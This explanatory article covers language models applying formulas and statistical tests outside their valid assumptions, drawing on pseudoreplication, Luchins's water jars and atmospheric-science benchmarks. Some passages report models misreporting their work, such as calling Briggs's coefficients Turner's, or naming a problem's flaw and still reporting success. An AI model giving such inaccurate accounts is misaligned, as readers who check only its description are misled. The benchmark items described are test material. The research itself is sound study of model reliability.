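# AI research assistants and methods carried into fields where their assumptions fail

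## What it means to use a method outside its assumptions

Language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn patterns from large collections of writing and code to produce new text. Researchers now use them to pick formulas, analyse data, suggest diagnoses and write code for calculations. Much of this work applies a method that has worked before to a new problem. This is usually sensible, but sometimes the method depends on a condition that the new problem does not meet, and the calculation can then finish without any error message and still give a wrong answer.

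A *method* is any fixed procedure for getting from given facts to an answer, such as a physical formula, a statistical test or a rule for reading symptoms. An *assumption* is a condition that must hold for the answer to be valid, and a *regime* is the range of conditions within which a formula or method holds. The school formula for the period of a pendulum, 2π√(L/g), where L is the pendulum's length and g the acceleration due to gravity, assumes a small swing. At 10 degrees to each side, it is off by about 0.2%. At 90 degrees, the true period is about 18% longer than the formula gives. The formula has no term for the size of the swing, so the calculation is the same at any angle. Anyone who relies on it at 90 degrees has *misapplied* the method, because the small-swing assumption fails there.

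A method's assumptions can fail because the field changes, as when an analyst runs a test designed for crop trials on hospital records. They can also fail because one number changes in an otherwise identical problem. Researchers who test language models have mostly changed the number, which is far easier to control. Their results don't directly show how the models handle a change of field.

### Ten patients, one hundred measurements

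Suppose a doctor gives a new drug to 10 patients and measures the change in each patient's blood pressure 10 times. The average change across the 100 readings is a fall of 2.5 units, and the standard deviation (roughly, a typical distance from the average) is 10. The doctor wants to know whether chance alone could have produced the fall.

The usual test divides the average by its standard error, which measures how far an average typically differs from the true value by chance. For n independent readings, the standard error is the standard deviation divided by √n, so here it is 10/√100 = 1. The ratio, called a z-score, is 2.5. If the drug did nothing, a z-score at least that far from zero would occur in about one in a hundred trials. That frequency, about 0.01, is the p-value. The doctor reports an effect because most fields treat a p-value below 0.05 as significant.

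The readings are not independent. Some patients respond more than others, so a patient's second reading resembles the first. Statisticians measure this resemblance with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in primary care patients with type 2 diabetes* defines as the variance between clusters divided by the sum of the variances between and within clusters. In the drug trial, each patient is a cluster. Let ρ be 0.5, so that half of the total variance comes from differences between patients.

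If one patient's m readings were independent, each with variance σ² (the standard deviation squared), their sum would have variance mσ². A correlation of ρ between readings adds ρσ² for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs, which brings the total to mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]. The bracketed expression is the *design effect*, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance of the average. With 10 readings per patient and ρ = 0.5, it is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5.

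The 100 readings therefore carry as much information about the drug's average effect as 100/5.5, or about 18, independent ones. The standard error grows by the square root of 5.5, from 1 to about 2.35. The z-score drops from 2.5 to about 1.07, and the p-value rises from about 0.01 to about 0.29. The average fall is still 2.5 units, but a fall of that size is now quite compatible with the drug having no effect.

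The analyst can fix this by averaging each patient's ten readings and testing the ten averages, which gives the same standard error of 2.35. Strictly, with only ten averages and an estimated standard deviation, the analyst should use the slightly wider t distribution, which puts the p-value nearer 0.31. A method that is valid where the usual one fails is a *replacement*, and introductory statistics courses teach this one.

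How much the correction matters depends on ρ and the size of the clusters. The effective sample for the 100 readings ranges from 100 with no correlation to 10 with perfect correlation. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* describes the same range for patients grouped by medical practice, from the number of individuals down to the number of practices. When clusters are large, even a tiny correlation can shrink the effective sample substantially. In *Differential associations of the timing and amount of social media use*, a 2026 survey of 364 students at ten institutions, a correlation of 0.02 within institutions would cut the effective sample to 213.

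Trained scientists often make this mistake. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, checked one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and found the mistake in 12% of the papers. Another 36% probably had it but reported too little to be sure. Lazic also gives an extreme example in which two rats, drawn from a population whose true average is 50, are measured ten times each. Treating the 20 measurements as independent gives a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ against the true hypothesis that the average is 50. Using one average per rat gives a p-value of 0.287.

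### Surface likeness and shared structure

A spreadsheet with ten readings from each of 10 patients looks almost exactly like one with a single reading from each of 100 patients. The psychology of analogy has terms for describing how they differ. *Structure-Mapping* (Gentner, 1983) divides what a person knows about a situation into attributes, which describe one object ("the sun is yellow"), and relations, which connect two or more ("the planet revolves around the sun"). When people hear that the hydrogen atom is like the solar system, they carry over the relations and drop the attributes, so they infer that the electron revolves around the nucleus but not that the nucleus is yellow.

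Gentner proposes that when people draw an analogy, they favour relations that belong to a connected system, especially a causal one. In comparing the solar system to an atom, they carry over "more massive than" because mass helps determine which body circles which. They leave out "hotter than", although it has the same grammatical form, because temperature plays no part in the orbits.

This gives several kinds of similarity. Two solar systems share both attributes and relations, which Gentner calls literal similarity. The atom and the solar system share mainly relations, which is analogy proper. A sunflower and the sun share only attributes, a "mere appearance" match that explains little. The two spreadsheets are an awkward case because they share nearly every attribute (units, columns, number of rows) and most relations. They differ in one relation, "comes from the same patient as", and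 the formula for the standard error depends on it.

Structure mapping explains how people generate candidate inferences, but Gentner says explicitly that whether those inferences are true is a separate question. A person can map a rich system of relations onto a new case and still be wrong about it, so someone has to check the assumption. People may also start from the wrong precedent. Reviewing later research in *Analogy*, Gentner (2025) reports that people tend to recall past cases by their surface features and often miss cases with the same underlying structure, though other researchers have disputed this generalisation. Experiments on language models are needed to find out whether they follow surface features or underlying structure.

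### Habit and the water jars

A method that has just worked can hold back even a person who looks at the right features. The American psychologist Abraham Luchins published the classic demonstration in 1942. He asked people to measure out a target amount of water using three jars of fixed capacity, A, B and C. In one problem the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units and the target is 100. The solution is to fill B, then pour off enough to fill A once and C twice, which leaves 127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100 units. The same method, B − A − 2C, solves several more problems.

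The "critical" problems that come next also have a shortcut. With jars of 23, 49 and 3 and a target of 20, the long recipe works, but so does 23 − 3. Shulman's *On Some Factors Influencing Mechanization in Problem Solving* (1951) reports that one of Luchins's groups, made up of college freshmen, used the long recipe in 77% of their solutions to the first two critical problems. Luchins called this the *Einstellung* effect, from the German word for a mental set.

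A slow method that gives the right answer is inefficient but not misapplied. The closer parallel to misapplication is the "extinction" problem, where the recipe fails. In the version reproduced in DePaul University's *The water jar problem*, the jars hold 28, 76 and 3, and the target is 25. The recipe gives 76 − 28 − 3 − 3 = 42, while the solution is simply 28 − 3. *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones* (Bilalić and McLeod, 2014) reports that Luchins's volunteers gave up on such a problem and said it was impossible.

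Luchins believed that practice beyond the first problem made no difference, but offered no systematic evidence. Crooks and McNeil (2009), in *Increased Practice with “Set” Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, tested this by randomly assigning 81 undergraduates to between 0 and 40 practice problems. The extinction problem was solved by 95% of those with no practice and 43% of those with 40 practice problems. That drop is large, but the exact shape of the curve is uncertain because the groups had only about 14 people each and there was no decline up to 10 practice problems.

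More encouragingly, Bilalić and McLeod found in chess that experts can abandon a habit when it stops working. They showed five expert players a position that could be won by a famous five-move sequence or a less familiar three-move one. All five insisted that the famous sequence was the fastest. When the experimenters moved one bishop to block it, the players easily found the shorter one. But a chess player can see on the board that the king escapes, just as a water-jar solver can see that 42 is not 25. The doctor with ten patients has no such sign, because a z-score of 2.5 looks like any other. If anything, these experiments probably understate the trouble with methods that fail without showing it.

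*Large Language Models are Fixated by Red Herrings* (Alavi Naeini, Saqur and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to language models, using word-grouping puzzles from the British quiz show *Only Connect* that contain deliberate false leads. The parallel with Luchins is loose, because his volunteers acquired their habit in a few minutes of practice, whereas a model's habits come from its training.

### Three ways to fail, and the opposite error

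A doctor who reports z = 2.5 for the ten patients may have gone wrong in any of three ways.

- The doctor never noticed that the readings are correlated. This is a failure of *recognition*, which means stating that the usual method does not apply.
- The doctor noticed, but did not know the design effect or think of averaging by patient. Recognition was there and the replacement was missing.
- The doctor noticed, perhaps even wrote "these readings are not independent" in the report, and ran the usual test anyway.

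A doctor may use a method outside its assumptions after overlooking a correlation, for lack of a replacement method, or after writing down the warning and ignoring it. All three errors produce the same number. Ran, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make this point about atmospheric science in *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models*. They found models declaring a formula invalid and then calculating with it. The distinction matters because each error needs a different remedy. A reminder to check assumptions can help in the first case, but it does nothing in the second, and there is little reason to expect much from it in the third. To tell the cases apart, an experimenter has to do more than mark the final answer. They could, for instance, ask whether the method applies, or supply the replacement and see whether the error disappears.

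A reviewer who is too suspicious can also raise a *false alarm*, which is the rejection of a sound method or problem statement. If the doctor had measured 100 unrelated patients once each, a reviewer who dismissed the result for "lack of independence" would discard good evidence. *Population sampling affects pseudoreplication* (2018) considers experiments that apply two treatments to the same mice. Ignoring the resemblance between measurements from the same mouse does not raise the rate of false positives if each mouse gets each treatment once, but it can if each mouse gets each treatment twice and the researcher wants to learn about mice in general. A blanket rule against repeated measurements would exclude the sound analysis as well as the faulty one.

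A model that objects to every method will object to all those whose assumptions fail, so a high recognition rate means little by itself. The useful measure is the difference between how often the model rejects methods whose assumptions fail and how often it rejects methods whose assumptions hold, which is zero for a model that objects to everything.

### Why counting needs matched pairs

A model that gets the ten-patient problem wrong may have misapplied the usual test, or it may be unable to compute a z-score at all. To tell which, researchers write a *matched pair*, two versions of a problem that differ in one condition. The usual method is valid in the *inside* version but not in the *outside* version. For the drug trial, the inside version has 100 patients with one reading each, and the outside version has 10 patients with ten readings each. Both can include the same average, the same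 standard deviation and a note that repeated readings from one patient have a correlation of 0.5. The correct z-score is 2.5 for the inside version and 1.07 for the outside version.

A wrong outside answer counts as misapplication only if the model can solve the inside version. Suppose a model attempts 100 pairs, solves 60 of the inside versions and fails 70 of the outside ones. If 40 of those failures come from pairs where the model also failed the inside version, they don't count. That leaves 30 failures among 60 usable pairs, a misapplication rate of 50% rather than 70%. Some of the 30 may be arithmetic slips, so it helps to look at the wrong answers themselves. An outside answer of 2.5 suggests that the model used the usual test, while an answer of 1.3 suggests a different error.

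Because of this restriction, two models that solve different inside versions have rates based on different problems, and a weak model's rate may be based on only the easiest few. These rates also don't measure how often misapplication happens in ordinary research. The experimenter chose the problems so that the usual method would fail in half of them, and nobody knows the corresponding share for the questions that scientists actually put to a model. Lazic's 12% is more practical because it measures errors in published work, but it covers only human authors in a single journal issue.

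Many current models have a *thinking mode*, a setting in which the model reasons at length before it answers, and users can often switch it on or off. This setting can change results greatly, so a success rate means very little unless the setting is reported with it. On one set of 46 atmospheric problems, Ran and colleagues found that GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, solved 78% with thinking off and at least 97% with it on.

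The other feature is that a model may work as an *agent*, running code and using tools over many steps. An agent given the doctor's spreadsheet might load the data, choose a test, run it and draft the report without anyone looking at the intermediate steps. It has more chances to catch the mistake than a model giving a single answer, because it can inspect the patient column or try a second analysis. But its choice of test may appear only in a script that runs without an error message, and a reader of the report would have to open the code to find that 10 patients had been counted as 100.

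## Atmospheric science formulas used outside their physical range

Carbon dioxide slows the escape of heat to space. Climate scientists measure the effect of an increase as *radiative forcing*, the change in the Earth's energy balance in watts per square metre (W/m²). Starting from the pre-industrial concentration of 280 parts per million (ppm), each extra ppm adds about 0.019 W/m², and multiplying that rate by the number of ppm added is accurate enough for a small rise. For a doubling to 560 ppm, this method gives 5.35 W/m². But each extra ppm has less effect than the one before, so the correct formula is logarithmic. For a concentration C, the forcing is 5.35 × ln(C/280), or 3.71 W/m² for a doubling. The linear answer is 44% too high, with no visible sign of an error in the calculation.

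Ran and colleagues collected 72 cases like this one to find out how often language models make the mistake. They call each case a *mechanism*: a physical situation with a familiar formula, a known limit beyond which it fails, and a replacement that holds there. The mechanisms come from textbooks and research papers in ten branches of atmospheric science and in neighbouring fields such as hydrology. One author checked every formula and its limit against the source, and a second did so independently. Five of the mechanisms look like this:

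| Quantity | Familiar formula | Fails when | Familiar and correct values in one example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Radiative forcing | Proportional to the rise in concentration | The rise is large | 6.72 and 4.35 W/m² |
| Snowmelt | Heat supplied, divided by the heat needed to melt ice | The snow starts below 0 °C | 38.9 and 28.2 mm |
| Settling speed of a tiny particle | Stokes's law, which treats air as a continuous fluid | The particle is about as small as the gaps between molecular collisions | 4.16 and 7.16 μm/s |
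| Width of a spectral line | Proportional to pressure | Pressure is so low that molecular motion sets the width | 0.415 and 18.0 MHz |
| Wind speed on a Doppler radar | Displayed speed equals true speed | The wind exceeds the radar's maximum measurable speed | 21.0 and −7.88 m/s |

### Four versions of each problem

Each mechanism has a matched pair of problems, one inside the formula's physical range and one outside it, plus two variants of the outside problem. One variant adds a sentence stating the correct formula. The other only warns that the standard treatment does not hold, without saying what replaces it. The warning should help a model that overlooked the limit, while a model that doesn't know the correct formula needs to be given it.

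Ran and colleagues accepted a mechanism only if the familiar and correct formulas agreed within 2% inside the familiar formula's valid range and differed by at least 15% outside it. For carbon dioxide, the linear and logarithmic formulas stay within 2% of each other up to about 291 ppm and reach a 15% difference near 370 ppm, so the problems skip the concentrations in between. An answer counted as correct if it fell within 5% of the right value, so a model that always uses the familiar formula passes every version set inside the range and fails every version set outside it. The 2% and 15% thresholds also exclude borderline cases, where working scientists probably have the most trouble deciding whether an approximation is good enough.

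To keep the problems fair, every version also had to contain all the quantities that the replacement needs, and neither the outside version nor the warning could name the replacement. Each mechanism had 20 sets of numbers, for a total of 5,760 problems. The models answered by writing a short program, which the researchers then ran.

### Large losses, and near-perfect scores with thinking on

All 16 open-model configurations scored lower outside a formula's physical range than inside it, by 13 to 57 percentage points. An open model is one that anyone can download, and a configuration is one model with thinking either on or off. Among larger models with thinking off, GPT-5.5 lost 12 points, its predecessor GPT-5.4 lost 20, and MiniMax-M3 lost 32.

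Ran and colleagues also used 46 *traps*, textbook problems with one condition changed so that the original method fails. With thinking on, the strongest models solved nearly all of them, with GPT-5.5 at 99% and DeepSeek V4 Flash, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, at 97%. The table compares these scores with the losses on the 72 mechanisms. "Originals" are the textbook problems before the change.

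| Model | Thinking | Points lost from inside to outside | Traps solved | Originals solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | On | Not reported | 99% | 93% |
| GPT-5.5 | Off | 12 | 78% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | On | Not reported | 97% | 91% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Off | 28 | 57% | 70% |
| GPT-5.4 | Off | 20 | 71% | 72% |
| MiniMax-M3 | Off | 32 | 15% | 32% |
| Gemma 4 31B | On | 13 | 94%* | 90%* |
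| Qwen3-8B | On | 53 | 29%* | 54%* |
| Qwen3-8B | Off | 31 | 9%* | 27%* |

*On 38 of the 46 traps.

The important gap is at the top of the table, where GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash have no thinking-on results for the 72 mechanisms, so we don't know whether their losses would disappear there too. The closest evidence comes from Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google. With thinking on, it solved 94% of the traps it attempted but still lost 13 points on the mechanisms, with a 95% interval of 4 to 24. A model can therefore score high on the traps and still have a real loss on the mechanisms. A smaller loss from GPT-5.5 would be a reasonable guess, but there is no direct evidence for it.

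Thinking does not reliably fix the problem for the smaller open models. It widened the loss for three of the seven that researchers tested with and without it. The loss grew most for Qwen3-8B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, from 31 to 53 points. Thinking raised that model's success on the traps from 9% to 29%, but raised it more on the original problems, where the usual method works, from 27% to 54%.

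### Where the traps come from

Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) introduced AtmosCoder-Bench, a set of 436 problems from 13 textbooks, in *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*. The traps grew out of this benchmark, which came with a first set of 67. In the trap that the most models failed, two balls, each 4 cm across, sit on a frictionless table at 43° north with their centres 8 cm apart. Someone pushes them directly towards each other at equal speed. The Earth's rotation bends both paths slightly to the right, and the question is how fast the balls must travel to just miss each other.

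The usual method assumes that the balls' paths bend only slightly. Let S be the starting distance, d the diameter, v the speed, and f the Coriolis parameter, which measures the effect of the Earth's rotation at that latitude. Each ball takes a time S/(2v) to reach the midpoint and drifts sideways by ½fv × [S/(2v)]², or fS²/(8v). They drift in opposite directions, so they are fS²/(4v) apart when they pass. Setting this equal to d gives v = fS²/(4d), or 3.98 micrometres per second.

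At that speed, a ball takes close to three hours to travel 4 cm, and its path curves too much for the approximation. Seen from one ball, the other follows a circle of radius 2v/f. The closest it comes is √(S² + (2v/f)²) − 2v/f, and setting that equal to d gives v = f(S² − d²)/(4d), or 2.98 micrometres per second. The usual formula leaves out only the d² term, which hardly matters when the balls start far apart compared with their size. Here d² is a quarter of S², so the usual answer is a third too high.

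Nine configurations attempted this problem three times each. Of the 27 attempts, 5 succeeded and 18 gave the value the usual method produces, although the same configurations could solve the original problem. Those 18 came from seven of the configurations, including frontier models.

This trap is the clearest example from the hardest group, in which a condition puts the problem outside the range where a formula holds. Models solved 42% of these traps, compared with 63% of those that depended on a geometric detail and 78 to 87% of the other kinds, such as a reversed wind direction or the wrong sort of average. In one trap about choosing the right formula, DeepSeek V4 Flash had to calculate how the wind was spreading and turning at 80° north on a spherical Earth. With thinking on, it included the latitude and the Earth's radius in its program, marked them "not needed", and used the flat-map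 formulas.

Across all 67 traps, counting only those whose original problem the model could solve, the failure rate ranged from 36% for Qwen3.5-9B with thinking off to 3% for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with thinking on. Ran and colleagues conclude in AtmosCoder-Bench that even frontier models are weak at judging when a familiar method stops working. That conclusion is stronger than an average failure rate of 3% supports, although the two-ball trap shows that strong models have blind spots.

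They also give a reason to distrust the 3%. To make sure each problem was fair, they admitted a trap only if a carefully reasoning frontier model could solve it. This excludes any trap that defeats every frontier model, so they treat the small figures at the top as lower bounds. GPT-5.5 also proposed 62 of the 67 traps and was then among the models tested.

The 46 later traps belong to a larger collection built on the same idea. If they had to pass the same check, selection explains part of the 97 to 99%. With thinking on, both frontier models did better on the traps than on the unaltered originals, which hints at such selection. The acceptance rules for the 72 mechanisms, by contrast, compare formulas with each other and don't require any model to succeed, and the set leans towards less common formulas. Scientists who use well-known textbook physics should probably give more weight to the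 traps, and those who rely on specialised corrections should give more weight to the mechanisms.

### Is it really the wrong formula?

Some wrong answers outside a formula's physical range may come from arithmetic slips or misremembered replacement formulas. In the four-version experiment, 32% to 69% of these wrong answers, depending on the open configuration, fell within 2% of the value the familiar formula gives. The share was 46% for DeepSeek V4 Flash with thinking off. Misapplication is therefore common but often accounts for only around half of the errors.

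Another possibility is that any change to a textbook problem makes it harder. To test this, AtmosCoder-Bench includes five rewrites each of 346 problems with new numbers, and five each of all 436 problems with new wording. The method remains valid in every rewrite. No configuration's score changed detectably, though a difference of about two points could have been missed. Models that can handle new numbers and wording are doing more than repeating a memorized answer.

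A stricter comparison is between traps that break the method and traps that change a geometric detail but leave the method valid. On 54 new traps, models lost 12.7 points more when the method was broken, with an interval of 4.4 to 21.3. The evidence for single configurations is weaker. Before running the experiment, Ran and colleagues set two thresholds for calling a model deficient. It had to lose at least 20 points on the mechanisms, and at least 15 points more on method-breaking traps than on geometric ones. Of the 16 open configurations, 15 met the first threshold and only one met both. With 38 traps in that test, the intervals for most models were too wide to determine whether the model was deficient.

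Multiple-choice tests can also hide the misuse of formulas. AtmosCoder-Bench compared multiple-choice answers with computed answers on 670 questions from an older atmospheric benchmark. Multiple choice raised scores by 12 to 39 points, after a correction for guessing. Models often calculated a badly wrong value and then picked the nearest option, so a model that uses an invalid formula can still get full marks.

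### Warnings help little, formulas help a lot

One extra version of each problem added a warning, which recovered between 0.7 and 8.4 points. The other stated the correct formula, which closed most of the gap, bringing accuracy to between 8 points below the inside score and 14 points above it. Accuracy can exceed the inside score because the inside version requires the model to recall the familiar formula.

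Other prompts had mixed effects. Asking a model to recall the relevant formulas before starting added 11 points for Qwen3.5-9B but only 1 for Qwen3-8B, which could easily be chance. Asking the model whether the standard treatment holds, then reminding it of its answer, changed overall accuracy by less than one point. One reason is that the models rarely judged the treatment invalid. With thinking off, Qwen3-8B did so on 1.6% of problems outside the formula's range, DeepSeek V4 Flash on 13% and Qwen3.5-9B on 18%.

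Giving the model the correct formula is a slightly unrealistic remedy, because anyone who can supply it has already done the hard part. A researcher could more realistically provide a handbook. On 17 mechanisms, DeepSeek V4 Flash with thinking off solved 23% of the problems outside a formula's physical range unaided. With a handbook of 60 formulas in its prompt, including the right one for every problem, it solved 54%. With only the right formula, it solved 97%.

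The handbook result suggests that lacking the replacement formula is only part of the problem. The 31-point rise from 23% to 54% reflects cases where having the formula available was enough. The other 43 points, from 54% to 97%, are cases where the model had the right formula in front of it and could calculate with it, but didn't pick it out. The two problems seem roughly similar in size, at least for this model on these 17 mechanisms. Ran and colleagues note that when a model fails to produce a formula, they can't tell whether it never learned the formula or failed to recall it. That difference matters for training, which in the same study mostly repaired mechanisms that a model could already solve occasionally.

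### Declaring a formula invalid and using it anyway

In a separate test, Ran and colleagues had DeepSeek V4 Flash, with thinking off, solve each problem and report alongside the answer whether the standard formula held. It said no for 32% of outside problems and 6% of inside ones. The difference of about 26 points means that its verdicts carry real information, even though it missed two thirds of the invalid cases. (It objected more than twice as often here as when the question came first, so the way of asking clearly matters.)

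Whether the model labeled a formula valid or invalid made no visible difference to the kind of mistake it made. Among its wrong answers outside the formula's physical range, 53% matched the familiar formula's value when it had labeled the formula invalid, and 52% when it had labeled it valid. If the label had affected the calculation, the mistakes that followed an "invalid" label should have come from another source, such as a misremembered replacement formula.

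This comparison covers only wrong answers, so it would miss any cases where a correct verdict led to a correct solution. The reminder experiment partly fills that gap. On the problems that DeepSeek V4 Flash had judged invalid, telling it to solve them accordingly changed accuracy by 2.5 points, with an interval from −1.9 to 8.4. The simplest explanation is that a model without a replacement formula has nothing else to calculate with. A human expert without the right formula could say so, but the models were asked for a number and gave one.

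Lack of knowledge doesn't explain every case. One trap in AtmosCoder-Bench requires calculating a speed that describes rising warm air, using a formula that needs the heat flow at the ground. The problem instead gives the average over the whole layer and states that the flow falls steadily to zero at the top, so the value at the ground must be twice the average. In one attempt, GPT-5.5 with thinking off correctly labelled the number in its code as a layer average, then put it straight into the formula, getting 2.80 metres per second instead of 3.53. GPT-5.5 can double a number, but the label had no effect on its calculation. Similarly, models sometimes state the flaw in an impossible engineering problem and still report success.

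Models can also name one method and use another. A problem about the smell from a factory chimney calls for Turner's coefficients to describe how the plume spreads. Of 23 responses that used Briggs's coefficients instead, 21 called them Turner's. AtmosCoder-Bench did not count this problem as evidence of a limit on what models can do, because Turner's charts have several published approximations and a different answer may still be physically sound. The false label is still a fault, because a reader who checks only the description would believe that the model had followed the instruction.

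### The formula matters more than the branch of science

Some mechanisms are hard for nearly every model. Among problems whose inside version the model had solved, differences between the 72 mechanisms explain 44% of the variance in how well the 17 configurations did on the outside versions. On seven mechanisms, every open configuration that could solve the inside version failed the outside version at least half the time. These include the warming effect of methane, which grows with the square root of its concentration; the evaporation of a falling raindrop, which speeds up as air rushes past; and the amount of air that sunlight crosses when the sun is near the horizon. When the sun is 3 degrees above the horizon, the flat-Earth formula underestimates how thick the haze is by 21%.

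The branch of science, by contrast, had no detectable effect. Ran and colleagues measured how much mechanisms in the same subfield resemble each other, using the same intraclass correlation that describes readings from one patient. The correlation was −0.06, indistinguishable from zero. But with only 11 subfields, some with few mechanisms, the test could easily have missed a moderate effect.

Even a precise estimate of zero would be weak evidence about moving between distant fields. Cloud physics and atmospheric chemistry use different formulas, but these problems all require calculating a number from a short description, and all rest on similar physics. Moving from there to medical diagnosis is a much larger step. AtmosCoder-Bench also applied its method to 131 problems from hydrology, soil mechanics, ecology and environmental chemistry, and five models ranked in the same order as on the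 atmospheric problems. But these were ordinary problems with no changed conditions, so the results show that general ability carries over and do not test misapplication.

### How wrong the old formula would be

In the four-version study, Ran and colleagues also calculated what the original method would give for 280 traps where the comparison makes sense. The median difference from the correct answer was 55%. The two answers differed by a factor of two or more in about half of these traps, and by a factor of more than ten in 19 of them.

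That calculation gives the size of the error that anyone would make by keeping the old method. It involved no language model, so the figure would be the same even if a model never made that error. The researchers built the traps so that the two answers would be far apart, so the figure doesn't estimate the typical error in research. It does show that misapplication in these problems causes more than a rounding error. A reader would perhaps notice a result that is ten times too large, but an error of 55% in an unfamiliar quantity could easily pass a quick check.

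### From single formulas to whole analyses

Most research calculations have many steps, and a bad choice in one of them can go unnoticed in the final map or average. Zhou, Qian and Leung (2026), of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, studied this in *Can We Trust LLMs for Complex Earth System Model Analysis?* They asked six language models to analyse river and rainfall output from an Earth system model, a computer simulation of the atmosphere, land and oceans. The seven tasks ranged from summarising river flow at six gauges to a 23-step comparison of the water cycle in six river basins. Each language model tried each task four times.

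When the models wrote their own Python scripts, only 9 of 168 runs (5%) matched the reference results. Another 111 crashed, and 21 gave obviously wrong output, such as a blank map. Zhou and colleagues call the remaining 27 runs (16%) *silent failures* because the script finished and the output looked plausible, but the numbers differed from the reference.

Many of the silent failures came from misapplied methods. To compare two maps with different grids, several models estimated each new value from its neighbours (bilinear interpolation). That works for a smooth quantity such as temperature, but it doesn't preserve the total amount of water, as the task required. In another task, five of the six models averaged daily river flow by month before looking for extremes, which smooths out the peaks. Other silent failures were simple mistakes, such as converting the units of the simulation but not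 of the observations, so the 16% doesn't measure how often models misapplied methods.

Letting the models repair their own scripts raised the number of silent failures from 27 to 66. Zhou and colleagues returned the error message after each crash, for up to three rounds. This rescued 61 of the 111 crashed runs, but only 6 of them became correct and 39 became silent failures. Error messages can help a model identify a missing file or mismatched array shapes, but a wrong averaging method runs without producing an error.

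A second model may not catch the error either, because different models tend to make the same choice. AtmosCoder-Bench has a similar case. On a problem about how the Earth's rotation alters gravity, 27 of 48 attempts gave the same wrong value and only 8 gave the right one, so a majority vote would have chosen the wrong answer.

Zhou and colleagues then stopped letting the models choose their own methods. They wrote 24 tools for standard operations, such as averaging over a river basin, and the models could only select and connect these tools. The success rate rose to 82%. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash got every run right, and Claude Opus 4.6 failed one of its 28. All 8 silent failures came from a smaller model, o4-mini, which often read "1985–1989" as two separate years.

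The contrast between 5% and 82% probably overstates the tools' benefit. A run counted as correct only if its numbers matched the reference bit for bit. In one silent failure, GPT-5 did not account for coastal grid cells that are partly ocean, and its basin averages were 1 to 2% off. That is a real error of method, but the averages would have passed under AtmosCoder-Bench's 5% tolerance. In a public review of *Can We Trust LLMs for Complex Earth System Model Analysis?* (2026), posted in September, an anonymous referee asked whether anyone had checked each silent failure to separate genuine mistakes from harmless numerical differences. The referee also asked whether the models that wrote their own scripts could call the same tools. If they could not, the comparison mixes the benefit of having good tools with the benefit of being forced to use them. If the reference results also came from those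 tools, an error in a tool would appear in both the run and the reference, and the run would count as correct.

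## Choosing a statistical test when the usual one does not fit the data

Statistical tests rarely have a clear limit like the concentration at which the linear forcing formula stops working, which a climate scientist can look up. The analyst has to judge from the data whether a test's assumptions hold, and statisticians disagree about how to do that. Many human analysts skip this step, so any evaluation of language models needs to use human performance as a baseline.

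### How often people check

*Expressing and Checking Statistical Assumptions* (Turcotte and Wu, 2025) examined 128 notebooks from Kaggle, a website where people publish data analyses as code with commentary. Only 11 of the notebooks included a check or mention of every assumption behind their statistical methods.

Turcotte and Wu then tested whether the assumptions held. Student's t-test, for example, compares the averages of two groups and assumes independent measurements, equal variances, and averages that would follow the bell-shaped normal distribution if the study were repeated many times. The researchers added automatic checks for such assumptions to common functions in the programming languages Python and R, then reran the notebooks. In 108 of them (84%), they found significant evidence against at least one assumption.

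That figure overstates the harm, because many tests still work when an assumption is slightly off, and a large sample can reveal departures too small to matter. A more useful measure is how often the conclusion depends on the choice of test. In 35 uses of a hypothesis test, or 11.5%, an equivalent test without the doubtful assumption would have led to a different conclusion. The original conclusion may still have been right in those cases, because tests that assume less also tend to miss more real effects. Automatic checks are also poor at detecting violations of independence, the assumption that fails for the doctor with ten patients, because independence depends mostly on how researchers collected the data.

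Statisticians disagree about whether analysts should test assumptions before choosing a method. Turcotte and Wu describe three simulation studies with conflicting advice. One recommends skipping these checks and always using Welch's t-test, a version of Student's t-test that allows unequal variances. Another found that the checks did little harm, and a third found that they helped a lot when the data were far from normal. Anyone who writes a benchmark with one correct answer per dataset therefore has to decide whether analysts should run these checks.

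### A benchmark that leaves the method open

*Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) introduces P-Bench, a benchmark of 425 tasks from economics, biology and medicine. Each task gives an agent a research question, a dataset and a description of the variables. The agent has to choose a method, run it in R, and report a p-value and whether the effect is significant at the 0.05 level. The tasks require 17 kinds of method, none of which accounts for more than 19% of the tasks, so an agent can't do well by always using the same test.

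One task closely resembles the case of the ten patients. Researchers in Tamil Nadu, India, tested whether therapy by phone relieves depression in older people who live alone. The dataset has 3,009 observations from 1,113 people, because the researchers measured most of them more than once. The reference analysis uses a mixed-effects regression, which accounts for the similarity between measurements of the same person, and gives a p-value of 0.876. The estimated effect is so close to zero that an agent could wrongly treat all 3,009 rows as independent and still get full marks.

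Miao and colleagues report two scores. *Raw* is the share of tasks on which the agent's decision matches the reference. *Strict* also requires the agent's p-value to be close to the reference p-value, meaning that the two differ by less than 0.5 when converted to z-scores. If the reference p-value is 0.01, for example, anything from about 0.002 to 0.038 passes.

They also divide the tasks into 203 easy and 222 hard ones. A hard task either requires a method that needs careful setup, such as survival analysis or a quasi-experimental design, or uses data to which the researchers added problems such as outliers. The table shows the average success rate of a single attempt, as a percentage.

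| Model | Easy, Raw | Easy, Strict | Hard, Raw | Hard, Strict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.9 | 64.7 | 58.3 | 30.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70.9 | 54.2 | 46.8 | 26.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.8 | 46.1 | 58.4 | 27.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 78.5 | 41.4 | 51.5 | 23.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 61.4 | 36.3 | 37.5 | 13.2 |

GPT-5.4's 58.3% on the hard tasks is worse than it looks. There are only two possible decisions, so a program that always gave the more common one would be right at least half the time. GPT-5.4 beats that program by 8 points at most. (DeepSeek V4 Pro can fall below 50% because unreadable answers count as wrong.)

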